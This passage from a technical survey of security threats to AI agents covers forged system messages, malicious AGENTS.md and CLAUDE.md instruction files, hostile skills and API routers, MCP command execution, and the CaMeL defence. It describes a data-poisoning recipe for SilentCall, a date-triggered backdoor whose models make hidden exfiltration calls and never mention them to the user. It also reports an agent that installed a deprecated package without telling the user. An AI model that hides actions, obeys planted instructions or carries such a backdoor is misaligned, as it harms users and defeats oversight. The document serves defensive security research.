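Every attacker so far has had to work around a system prompt they couldn't change, but many papers drop this restriction. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests teams of four agents that share a job, and lets the attacker add hostile instructions to the system prompts of one or more of them. The attacker knows each agent's role and tools but nothing about the model's parameters. The paper doesn't specify who would have this access, and the possible attackers differ greatly in what else they can do.

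The agent's operator writes the system prompt and can change it at any time. A dishonest operator hardly needs to change it, because the operator also runs the host, sees the whole context and chooses the tools. Someone who breaks into the operator's systems, or secretly changes its software, may gain much of this power. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* describes one such case, in which an attacker hijacked Amazon Q, a programming assistant, through a GitHub pull request containing instructions to wipe the user's files and cloud resources.

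Other candidates can only supply text, such as people who write skills or custom assistants and anyone who can put a file where an agent looks for instructions. They cannot edit the operator's prompt, but the host loads their text with similar authority, much as it loads tool descriptions. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, all of this text belongs to Mₜ.

### What system-level standing is worth

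Model providers label each message in the context with a role: system, user, tool, or assistant for the model's own earlier replies. They train models to give system messages the most authority. Some websites accidentally give outsiders this authority, so its value to an attacker can be measured. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 plugins that add a customer-service chatbot to a website, and found them on 10,417 sites.

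Eight of the plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, had the visitor's browser resend the earlier conversation with every new message and never checked whether the visitor had changed it. A visitor could insert a fake chatbot reply or, with seven of the eight plugins, a fake system message. The site owner's prompt stayed in the context, so the visitor could add to it but not delete it.

Kaya and colleagues tried to extract the system prompts of 300 live sites. A plain request worked on 1% of them, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. Altogether, 219 sites revealed their prompts.

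In a simulated shop, they then tested two more harmful goals on 11 models. One was to make the chatbot write code, which the site's owner would pay for. The other was to make it misuse a notification tool to post a malicious link in a channel the whole company reads. The five OpenAI models accept system messages at any point in a conversation, which allows a comparison of all three roles. Each percentage below comes from 50 trials.

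| Goal | Owner's system prompt | Forged system message | Forged earlier reply | Visitor's own message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code | Few limits | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| Write code | Forbids unrelated tasks | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| Write code | Also forbids coding | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Post the link | Few limits | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| Post the link | Forbids unrelated tasks | 40% | 34% | 0% |
| Post the link | Also forbids coding | 60% | 36% | 2% |

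The same request for code never worked as a visitor's message but almost always worked as a system message. Stricter prompts helped prevent coding but not misuse of the tool. The message's role mattered less for some models. Three Gemini models posted the link in all 90 trials when the instruction came in an ordinary visitor's message, so an attacker had nothing to gain from forging a system message. All 11 models date from 2024 and 2025.

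A visitor who forges messages is a user attacking the site's owner, whereas the office assistant's user is the victim. But the study also found a way for a third party to get text into a system message. Seven plugins scraped text from the website, which could include customer reviews, and inserted it as a system message. Kaya and colleagues checked 100 shops that used the most popular of these plugins, and 13 of the chatbots could repeat details from reviews. Anyone who posted a review on one of those 13 sites might have been adding system-level text to other customers' conversations.

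Planted text succeeded against the OpenAI models in the simulated shop, under the most permissive prompt, in 38% of trials when it arrived as a system message and in 8% when it arrived as tool output. The maker of the most popular plugin has since stopped visitors from forging messages. The second most popular plugin still accepts forged messages but now logs a warning.

### Files that agents treat as instructions

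Coding agents look for instructions in the folder where they work. OpenAI's Codex reads a file named AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Developers use these files to explain, for example, how to run a project's tests.

ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla*, a Finnish article about a report by the security firm Check Point, shows how strongly such a file can influence an agent. Claude Code at first refused to help an intruder break into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies. The intruder then put instructions for penetration testing, which normally means an authorised attack to test defences, into CLAUDE.md, and Claude Code followed them in all later sessions. Over 34 sessions, the intruder's 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands. The attacker was again the user, but a stranger who can place the file can influence somebody else's agent just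 as persistently.

An outsider would have to compromise OpenAI's systems or software releases to change the system prompt that OpenAI wrote for Codex, but could supply an AGENTS.md file just by getting a small text file into the right folder. If that folder is in a shared repository, everyone who copies the project gets the file. NVIDIA's AI Red Team showed that a malicious software package can also inject instructions through AGENTS.md, although whoever wrote the package can already run code on the machine.

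### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes a coding agent on a customer's computer that tried to install function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. The security firm's software blocked the installation, and no hostile code ran. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, outside any project. The file was written for Codex and disguised as ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

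The firm's researchers then ran the same file in an isolated virtual machine, only once, and Codex installed and ran the real package, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Most of their tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. Codex ran the planted program in more than 90% of attempts, whatever the user had asked for. The attack required the user to start Codex in the Downloads folder and to have already trusted that folder by working there.

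Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* explains that before installing the package, Codex added the attacker's server to its own computer-wide settings, so every later session in any folder would load it. This gave the direct route to an attacker who had been able to write only text.

Claude Code was much harder to fool, so the researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md with a different goal. The file asked the agent to save a settings change that would send its requests to a server the researchers controlled, presented as a company's internal gateway. Claude complied about half the time. The requests carried the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code in the same session. Forever Security claims to have reproduced "the whole attack" on both products, but only the Codex tests used the file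 from the customer's machine.

Nobody has shown how the original file arrived. The researchers built a web page that saves an AGENTS.md file to the Downloads folder without asking the visitor, so a website could have delivered it. Clubic reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration with a harmless file. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes delivery through the browser as the researchers' assumption. The customer could also have downloaded the file as part of something else, or another program could have written it.

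The number of people at risk is uncertain too. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and Clubic adds that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times. But these customers are companies, so the figure could reflect a few employees at each. Forever Security also sells protection against such attacks.

OpenAI and Anthropic could do more to protect users from downloaded instruction files, although Gal Weizman and fellow researchers argue that the companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as designed. A host could ask the user before it loads a downloaded instruction file, as operating systems do before they run a downloaded program. The existing safeguard, which asks whether the user trusts the whole folder, is weak. Weizman says in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke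 the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that everyone clicks "Trust", because a coding agent is unusable in a folder without it.

### Skills and what a defender can see

Users install the same kind of text deliberately when they add a skill, a package of written instructions and sometimes scripts. Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open standard in late 2025, according to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*. A skill's author can influence the model through the instructions and run code through the scripts.

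Suppose the office assistant has a skill for writing reports, and the skill includes an instruction to send a copy of every summary to an outside archive. The host's log shows that the skill was in the context and that `send_email` later received a second address, but not whether the address came from the skill, the quarterly report or the user's saved notes. Help Net Security, summarising a white paper by Noma Security, says that tracing an action to a particular instruction in a skill is guesswork. But with an MCP tool, a defender can record the arguments sent and the response returned.

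This contrast makes tools look more transparent than they are, because a log of calls would not have exposed the theft by postmark-mcp. A reviewer can at least read a skill's instructions before installation, but can't read the code of a remote tool.

Noma also points out that skills usually change only when the user updates them, so they are less exposed than many MCP servers to an attack like ETUDE. This advantage disappears if the agent installs skills automatically. Chu warns that a single malicious entry in a shared registry can then reach every such agent, and that checking hashes does not show what the instructions will make the model do.

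### SilentCall: an attacker who trains the model

An attack through skills or instruction files still works only if a model reads the attacker's text and obeys it. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with nearly the opposite powers, who trains a model and publishes its weights but does not control the computer that runs it, the user's requests or any monitoring. The user chooses the model for its benchmark scores and does not inspect the weights.

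The researchers built the training data as follows.

1. A language model wrote about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does programming work by running commands.
2. Each conversation became a clean example, with a year before 2026 in the system message.
3. Each also became a poisoned example, with the year 2026 in the system message and one extra command that uploads data to the attacker's storage.
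4. The two versions were otherwise identical, including the assistant's reply to the user, which described only the work the user had requested.

The two versions differ only in the year, so the model learns to make the extra call when it sees that year. It also learns not to mention the call, because none of the replies in its training data do. The original model, given the same call and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies.

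Pallakonda and colleagues trained poisoned versions of two small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. When the system message gave the year as 2026, the models made a malicious tool call in at least 99.6% of 1,000 requests. With an earlier year, they did so in at most 0.6%. When the models always gave their most probable output, none of their replies mentioned the malicious call. In 95% to 97% of cases, they made the correct call as well, so the user's work still got done.

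Ordinary tests would not have exposed the larger model, because its average over 18 benchmarks was within 0.6 percentage points of the original's. The smaller one scored about six points lower. A careful user might have noticed the drop without suspecting a backdoor, since harmless retraining can also lower scores.

The attack took relatively little data. In 161 training runs on the smaller model, no model acquired the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000. Adding clean examples did not prevent the backdoor but helped to hide it. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misfired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. These thresholds come from one small model and one malicious command, so other attacks may need more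 or less data.

### How well the backdoor can be detected

Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways of finding the backdoor.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The tool calls | Caught every malicious call and flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Make the model's output more random and watch for malicious calls | The weights and a way to recognise such calls | Detected the backdoor |
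| Compare the weights with those of a cleanly trained model | The original model and the publisher's training recipe | Detected the backdoor |
| Run alignment benchmarks | The benchmarks and a cleanly trained model | Could not tell poisoned models from clean ones |

The first method is the only one that works without access to the model's weights. A small classifier labels each call safe, warning or critical, and a language model then reads the conversation behind each critical call to decide whether the user's request justifies it. The classifier alone would have flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls, and the language model's review lowers that to 1.73%. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would still raise three or four false alarms daily.

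Every malicious call in the test contained the same command, a blatant upload, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor can detect that command in thousands of different conversations. A backdoor that just changed the recipient of an email would probably be harder to catch.

This kind of attacker doesn't need to place any text in the context when the agent runs. An honest host might supply the trigger by writing the date into the office assistant's system prompt, and filtering web pages and tool descriptions would not block this trigger. But the attacker first has to persuade someone to adopt the weights, and must choose the trigger and the destination before publishing them. Unlike the developer of `clean_text`, who can revise the tool every week, the attacker cannot change a copy of the model after someone has downloaded it.

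### The proxy between the agent and the model

An attacker can also control what appears to be the model's output without changing the model's weights. Many agents reach their model through an API router, an intermediary that offers several providers' models at one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the router receives the agent's request, attaches credentials from one of its own accounts with the provider, forwards the request and returns the reply. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider. The router can therefore read and change both requests and replies, and the agent cannot tell whether the reply it receives is the provider's.

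In the notation of Siu and colleagues, the router can leave the model f untouched and still change the context f reads, including the operator's system prompt. It can also replace the action aₜ before the host carries it out. If the model calls `send_email` with Ann's address, the host may receive a call with the attacker's address instead. Safety training cannot prevent this substitution, because it happens after the model has answered. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) notes that a coding agent's replies may contain commands and file edits, so a router that alters them can change the project.

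Some routers already do this. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes a study in which researchers bought access to 28 paid routers, collected 400 free ones, and ran an isolated coding agent through each. Nine of the 428 changed a tool call into one that ran the attacker's command or installed the attacker's software. Seventeen of the free routers used cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

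These routers came from online marketplaces, small shops and public communities, so the 2% that changed tool calls may not be typical of established commercial services. A brief trial can also miss a hostile router. One acted only after 50 requests, and another only when the agent was working without human approval on projects in certain programming languages. Such conditions hide an attack from testers, as SilentCall's date does.

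A user may also end up behind a hostile proxy without choosing one. The researchers' CLAUDE.md file turned their server into a proxy for Claude Code. In the next session in that folder, the server could pose as the model and tell the agent to run commands with its protective restrictions switched off. ETN reports that Check Point had found a flaw, since fixed, that could similarly route a developer's session through an attacker's server.

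### When the assumption holds

Assuming that the attacker has no control over the model means assuming that the weights are the ones an honest developer trained and that their output reaches the host unaltered. Both assumptions are reasonable when the agent connects directly to a major developer's service and the attacker is a stranger who files a GitHub issue or a supplier of one tool, because neither attacker has access to the developer's systems.

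Whether downloaded weights can be trusted depends on who trained that particular copy. An exact copy of a major developer's release, verified against the developer's own hash, deserves about as much trust as the developer, but a version retrained by an unknown account does not, even if it scores well. Running that version on one's own machine removes the router but not any backdoor in the weights. A third-party router makes the second assumption doubtful even if the model behind it is sound.

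The assumption can also fail during an attack. A tool whose code can edit the host's settings could redirect the agent to another model, as the CLAUDE.md file did. A threat model that gives the attacker control of a tool's code but not of the model therefore has to specify that the tool cannot edit those settings.

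## Whether an installed tool counts as an attacker

A host's settings usually hold the command that starts each MCP server on the user's machine. In April 2026, the firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software development kits will run any command they find there, even one that doesn't start an MCP server. Anthropic answered that the mechanism works as intended. The disagreement matters for any threat model in which the attacker supplies a tool, because that attacker also depends on the user agreeing to run something.

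### Four ways to choose the command

MCP calls this kind of connection stdio, after the standard input and output channels through which programs on one machine exchange text. The software kit runs the command and returns a connection to the new server. If the command starts something other than a server, the kit returns an error, but only after the command has run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a systemic vulnerability, because anyone who can choose the command can run programs with the host's permissions.

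OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways for an outsider to choose it.

- Some web applications let visitors add an MCP server and type in its command. LangFlow, an open-source framework that IBM owns, did not even require a login.
- Other applications accepted only certain commands, but OX got round the restriction through the arguments of a permitted one.
- A coding assistant may read a hostile web page and obey an instruction to add an entry to its own settings.
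- Some applications offered visitors no option for a local server but still accepted one in a hand-made request.

OX ran commands on six live commercial platforms in this way. Only the attack on coding assistants involves a model that reads the attacker's text. In the other three attacks, the attacker is a stranger using a web application, and the victim is the application's operator.

OX Security's headline figures, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations, reflect how widely people use the software more than how many systems an attacker could enter. A program that always starts the same server with a fixed command is safe from these attacks, and OX calls that the intended use. The figure closest to a measurement is the 7,374 vulnerable public servers that OX found with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security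 Report*.

### The case for treating a tool as installed software

OX contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026, and flyingpenguin quotes Anthropic's reply that the design is "a secure default". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes another Anthropic statement that this is not a valid vulnerability because changing the settings file "requires explicit user permission".

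The point about permission applies to coding assistants, most of which ask before they edit their settings, but not to the web applications, where a stranger supplies the command and nobody approves it. For the web applications, LangChain, whose library passes commands on to MCP's kit, told OX that an application's author must check any input from untrusted sources.

Anthropic's position is strongest as a claim about software in general. A game or a spreadsheet program can usually open the same files as the person who starts it, and people don't usually consider this a flaw in the operating system. A vulnerability lets someone do something they weren't allowed to do, so a function that starts programs gives no new power to someone who may already choose which programs the computer starts. The software engineer's blog den.dev concludes that users should treat a local MCP server like any other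 program and install it only from a source they trust.

The vendors are also fairly consistent in treating an attack as a flaw when it bypasses the user's approval, but not when the user approves something without understanding it. Among the coding assistants, only Windsurf received a public vulnerability entry (CVE-2026-30615), because it changed its settings and ran the new command without asking the user. Charikov and colleagues also bypassed the user's approval in Cursor, through a flaw that Cursor fixed and that OX traces to the same core issue.

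OX's proposed remedies would not stop a hostile tool either. OX suggested that developers fix the permitted commands in advance, or that the kit run arbitrary commands only if developers set an option marked as unsafe. But the user meant to approve the command that starts `clean_text`, so it would be on any list of permitted commands.

### The case against relying on approval

OX's researchers reply in ITPro's article that "developers are not security engineers" and that nobody can expect tens of thousands of them to discover the same danger separately. OX's more than 30 reports to separate projects support this argument. When so many teams misuse one function, changing the function takes less work than correcting every team's use of it.

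According to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the maintainers' main argument is that a universal standard must stay flexible. That is a good reason not to forbid commands, but not a reason to reject an option marked as unsafe, which would let developers run anything. OX has the better argument on this narrow point, although developers might soon copy the option from project to project without thinking. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, so the decision is no longer formally Anthropic's.

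Users are in a worse position than developers. The command they approve names a program without describing what it does, and they may not be able to find out who wrote it. A later OX survey, *Plug and Pray*, identified an owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Sometimes the user does not choose the tool. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs on real sessions in which a coding agent installed or suggested an abandoned MCP server. In 98% of them, the user had not named the package, and the agent apparently remembered it from the model's training data. Glow Labs looked only at sessions with an abandoned server, so the 98% does not measure how often agents install or suggest one. In one session, the agent looked the package up and read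 that it was deprecated, then installed it without telling the user.

One of these servers, which lets an agent control a browser, has a bug through which a prompt injection can run any command on the machine. The user has approved web browsing, and the host treats that approval as covering those commands too. Nobody has yet seen an attacker use the bug.

Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* reports a similar problem with lasting approvals. OX connected a malicious server to Claude Code, running the old model Haiku 3.5. The server requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". It then requested a file of credentials and received it without another prompt. Anthropic replied that "always allow" is documented to work this way. It also said that a model's ability to notice malicious content is a best-effort measure and not a security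 boundary, which leaves the user's original approval as the only boundary.

A tool's author can do harm without exploiting a bug, as the publisher of postmark-mcp did. Anthropic is right that running a configured command is not a bug in MCP, but that has little bearing on whether a threat model should include the tool's author.

### What the written rules cover

MCP's own documents treat consent and understanding as separate matters. *MCP What are Security and Trust & Safety principles in specification?*, a blog post from January 2025, reproduces the specification's principles as they stood then. Users must "explicitly consent to and understand" all data access and operations, and a host must obtain their consent before it exposes their data to a server. The specification's overview likewise asks for explicit consent before any tool call. The requirement to understand is more demanding, because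 a click can prove that the user consented but not that they knew what the tool's code would do.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, as it stood in July 2026, places much less responsibility on the software kits. It says the kits do not try to protect the client from a malicious local server, because such a server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". It adds that stdio "is not a sandbox" and that anyone who runs a server with reduced permissions must enforce the restriction themselves. The maintainers still accept reports about flaws in the specification or the official kits, such as authentication bypasses, leaked access tokens and injection. The policy lists injection among programming errors, and its scope summary does not mention poisoned tool descriptions or a model that obeys them.

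Yet Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, in a draft from the same month, lists hostile local servers among the attacks developers should consider. Its examples include a malicious command in a client's settings and a malicious program inside the server. The documents are compatible because the maintainers regard the supplier of a local server as a possible attacker but expect the host and the user to deal with that attacker.

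Anthropic's bug-bounty rules, which govern payments to outsiders who find and report flaws, make a similar distinction. As of February 2026, Anthropic's *Security Policy* for its example MCP servers offered no bounties for flaws in them because they are teaching examples and not finished products. Another version, Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the same collection, goes further and accepts vulnerability reports only about the official kits, not the servers. A bounty for the kits would not cover a poisoned tool description in a third party's server, because that server is even further removed from Anthropic's own code.

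A flaw outside the bounty can still get fixed, as the three that Cyata found in `mcp-server-git` were. But the maintainers of the browser server, which they had archived in May 2025, closed Glow Labs' report as out of scope. The abandoned packages that Glow Labs counted had received more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, so describing these servers as teaching material no longer matches how people use them.

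Some vendors include a tool's supplier among the attackers in their threat models. Vault is HashiCorp's product for storing passwords and keys. The company's *Security model for Vault MCP server* covers attackers who change a remote server's tools after the user has approved them, and malicious servers that override a trusted server's tools. It excludes weaknesses in the underlying model and its training data.

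### What "realistic" can mean

People who call an attack realistic may mean that the rules permit it, that it takes few resources, or that somebody has done it, and each of these claims requires different evidence.

MCP's rules and the vendors' replies show that a supplier can write any description and any code, and that nothing in the protocol prevents the code from doing harm once the user has agreed to run the tool. *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (2025) adds 114 malicious MCP servers to this evidence. The researchers built the servers as demonstrations, so the number doesn't indicate how many attackers there are.

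Publishing a hostile tool also takes little effort. OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP registries and reports that nine accepted it without review, while GitHub's managed registry blocked it. Tech Trenches' *AI Agent Platforms* reports that publishing on ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account. Getting people to install the tool is harder, which is why a borrowed name like Postmark's is so useful to an attacker.

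A threat model can permit an attack that takes few resources but that nobody uses. GRAFT's tuned descriptions take few resources to produce, but none has been identified in use in the available counts of malicious tools. Conversely, the malicious skills that researchers find in public registries are often crude, and a study of the cleverest possible attack would miss most of them.

### Counts of malicious skills

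The most careful independent count is by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries and narrowed them down in three steps.

1. A program searched the scripts for suspicious patterns, and a language model helped search the written instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate several times in an isolated environment with fake credentials. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address.
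3. Two researchers independently reviewed those 762 by hand. The study confirmed 157 skills as malicious, and the registries removed all of them.

That is one skill in about 630. The true number in those registries was probably higher, because the researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. They also stopped each test after 60 seconds, so a skill that waits for a particular date or request could have passed.

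There were far fewer attackers than malicious skills. One actor, who used a template to imitate well-known brands, accounted for 54.1% of the malicious skills, or about 85. Liu and colleagues also found that attackers tended to specialise. Skills that stole credentials by running remote code were less likely to manipulate the agent through hostile instructions, and vice versa.

Security companies have published other counts, with very different results.

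| Who counted | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, two registries | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| ESET, public skills since March 2026 | Nearly 900,000 | More than 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| Snyk, ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Cisco, ClawHub | About 4,000 | More than 800 | About 20% |

The ESET figures come from the blog Live in the Future, and the Cisco figures from *SKILLLITE* (2026), whose percentage implies the registry's size. Cisco's share is ten times what Snyk found in the same registry. Snyk counted only skills whose written instructions contained a malicious payload confirmed by a person. The companies may also have looked at different times, and a single campaign can fill a small registry quickly. All three sell security products. Their counts can't establish a general rate, but they are consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that public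 registries contain malicious skills and that most skills are not malicious.

### What the flagged tools do

OX's *Plug and Pray*, published in November 2026, examined 542,207 components from npm, PyPI (Python's package registry), MCP servers and skills between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's article reports percentages of the components that OX flagged, but not how many it flagged.

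| | Flagged MCP servers | Flagged skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection or tool poisoning | 22% | 26% |
| Code that runs at installation or import | 16% | 0% |

OX concludes that instructions to agents have become a separate attack path. The table supports that, but it does not show that the route through the model is more common than the direct route. The second row leaves out code that does harm later, when the agent calls the tool, as postmark-mcp did. At least 62% of the flagged servers showed neither feature, so OX must have flagged them for other reasons.

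The 0% for skills is easy to misread, because many skill attacks use text to persuade a model or a person to install hostile code. An npm package can run code during installation, but a skill is mostly a folder of text, so an attacker who wants to run a program through a skill asks somebody to install it. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 607 of them (86.3%) claimed to need other software that the user or the agent had to install first. The paper concludes that most of them apply ordinary software supply-chain abuse to skills, and that they reflect a few large campaigns. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found a similar pattern in a separate collection, where 34 of 82 skills with a hidden payload were malicious installers.

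OX also found that 44% of the flagged skills told the agent to send data out. Only 26% contained prompt injection, so at least 18% had such an instruction without OX classifying it as injection. Some of these skills may be legitimate, since a skill that posts reports to a company's chat system must also send data out. Any count of flagged tools may overstate how many are malicious. Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious only about a fifth of the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously in their tests.

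### Do attackers start with a harmless version?

According to Infosecurity Magazine, 82% of those flagged were malicious in the first version OX observed. The figure follows two statistics about MCP servers, and it is unclear from the article whether it covers only servers or every flagged component. Either way, it suggests that attackers who start with a harmless version, as in postmark-mcp and the ETUDE experiment, are a minority.

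That would make sense, because an attacker has no reason to hold an attack back for an update when the registry reviews nothing. The gate in Kan and colleagues' experiment did review tools. If more registries begin to check new tools, the share of attacks that arrive in updates will probably rise.

But the first version OX observed need not be the first one published. Suppose that of 100 malicious servers, 60 were hostile from release and 40 turned hostile later. If 22 of those 40 had turned before OX first looked, OX would record 82 as malicious from the beginning and put the share of late attacks at 18% instead of 40%. OX's survey began in July 2026, so it could have seen harmless versions replaced before then only by collecting old releases. Even frequent checks could miss a change as early as postmark-mcp's, which came about two days after its first release.

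Some late attacks would not appear in the data. OX reports that 67% of MCP servers ran on their publishers' own machines, where outsiders cannot inspect the code. A supplier who changes that code but leaves the description alone may never be flagged. The survey also misses any tool that was harmless until October and turned hostile in December. One bias works in the other direction, since a registry may delete a blatantly hostile tool before OX sees it. The other biases seem larger, so 82% is more likely to be too high than too low, although nobody has measured by how much.

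The figure also counts components, not the people who installed them. A tool that works properly at first has time to attract users before it becomes malicious. Suppose 82 tools are malicious from the start and get 50 installations each, while 18 become malicious later and get 1,000 each. The 18 would account for 81% of all installations. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a real case. Zenity Labs found attackers who had copied existing skills on the registry skills.sh, left them harmless while they gained users, and then added instructions to steal credentials. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations, though that doesn't count separate users, and some people may have installed only a harmless version.

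An attacker can skip the wait by taking over a package that people already trust. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes self-spreading malware that compromised more than 170 software packages in the first of two waves in May and June 2026. Those packages accounted for over 518 million downloads, presumably mostly of earlier, safe versions. Updates are therefore a greater risk than new uploads for a company that relies on a few popular tools, though a registry that wants to remove as many hostile tools as possible should still concentrate on new uploads.

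## Defences and the attacker each one assumes

A defence's ability to stop a hostile tool depends partly on whether its designers treated the tool's supplier as a possible attacker. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) gives an unusually strong guarantee against text planted in a document or web page. That guarantee is weaker when the attacker can also write a tool's description, and it does not cover the tool's code.

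### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL develops Willison's 2023 idea of dividing an agent's work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes three parts.

- The planner is a model that reads the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. It does not read documents, web pages or tool outputs.
- The quarantined model reads that material but cannot call tools. It only returns values, such as a date or a summary.
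- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, and before each tool call it runs a policy that allows or denies the call.

Suppose somebody has written in the quarterly report that Ann has a new address and that all her mail must go there. The user asks the office assistant to email Ann a summary, and Ann's real address is in the user's contacts.

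1. The planner writes a program that opens the report, has the quarantined model summarise it, looks up Ann in the contacts and sends her the summary.
2. The interpreter calls `read_file` and labels the report's text as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the report, planted instruction included, and returns a summary. The instruction may fool it, but it has no means of sending anything.
4. The interpreter takes Ann's address from the contacts and calls `send_email`.

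Ann receives the summary, perhaps with a false sentence about her new address. The planted text could not change the recipient because the planner had chosen the source of the address before any model read the report. Security researchers call this property control-flow integrity, which means the attacker can't change which tools run, in what order or under what conditions. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, the model that chooses the actions receives p and Mₜ but not the observations in Tr.

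A small change to the request removes this protection. If the user asks the assistant to send the summary to "the contact named in the report", the quarantined model must extract an address from text that the attacker has edited, and the program passes that address to `send_email`. Only the policy can then prevent the theft. The interpreter records that the address came from the report, so a policy that accepts recipients only from the user or the contacts would deny the call. It would also deny the call when the attacker has not edited the report, unless the host asks the user to approve the address.

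### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Other research groups have re-run CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplaces and banks. The table gives results from *AgentSys* (2026) and *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026). The task figures are for runs without an attack.

| Re-run | Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
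|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys* | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.0% | 30.7% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.1% | 15.5% | 0% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports another re-run, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks. All these groups were presenting rival defences, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's published code to its set-up, so a carefully tuned installation might do better. Still, in all the re-runs CaMeL stopped every attack and left the agent unable to do much of its work. It also slowed the agent. On 200 AgentDojo cases, Li and colleagues measured an average of 82 seconds with CaMeL and 6 without it.

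CaMeL fails some tasks because it plans in advance. When a user asks the assistant to carry out a clean-up list in a file, the planner can't write the necessary steps because it never sees the list. CaMeL's policies reduce task completion further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed in AgentDojo's simulated bank. Operators therefore have a strong incentive to leave them off.

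### Attacks that change only a value

Running CaMeL without its policies exposes the agent to attackers who falsify data instead of planting instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% of the time against this version of CaMeL. The quarantined model sometimes extracted the attacker's value instead of the genuine one, and the program then used that value as planned.

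None of the attacks succeeded against CaMeL's strict mode, which applies policies and tracks how untrusted values influence the program's choices. In the normal mode, the researchers found that a value lost its "untrusted" label when the quarantined model extracted it from a tool's reply, so the policies let it through. They reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. They also warn that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

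Garby and colleagues identify two subtler gaps in CaMeL's tracking. The first arises when a program changes a variable only if a secret condition holds, such as an account balance being above some limit. CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the change happens, but an unchanged value also reveals something about the balance. The second gap is in the software around the interpreter, which retries failed programs. Whether a policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and nothing tracks how many bits leak over repeated runs.

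These gaps probably matter little if the attacker can only edit the quarterly report, because exploiting them requires a program with a particular structure, and the planner writes the program without reading the report. They would matter more if the attacker could influence the planner.

### Steering a plan down a branch it already contains

An attacker may not need to influence the planner if they can predict its plan. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied this attacker when they extended CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The attacker controls part of what the screen shows, such as an advertisement, but cannot influence the planner. They know the user's task and the agent's tools, and can roughly predict the plan.

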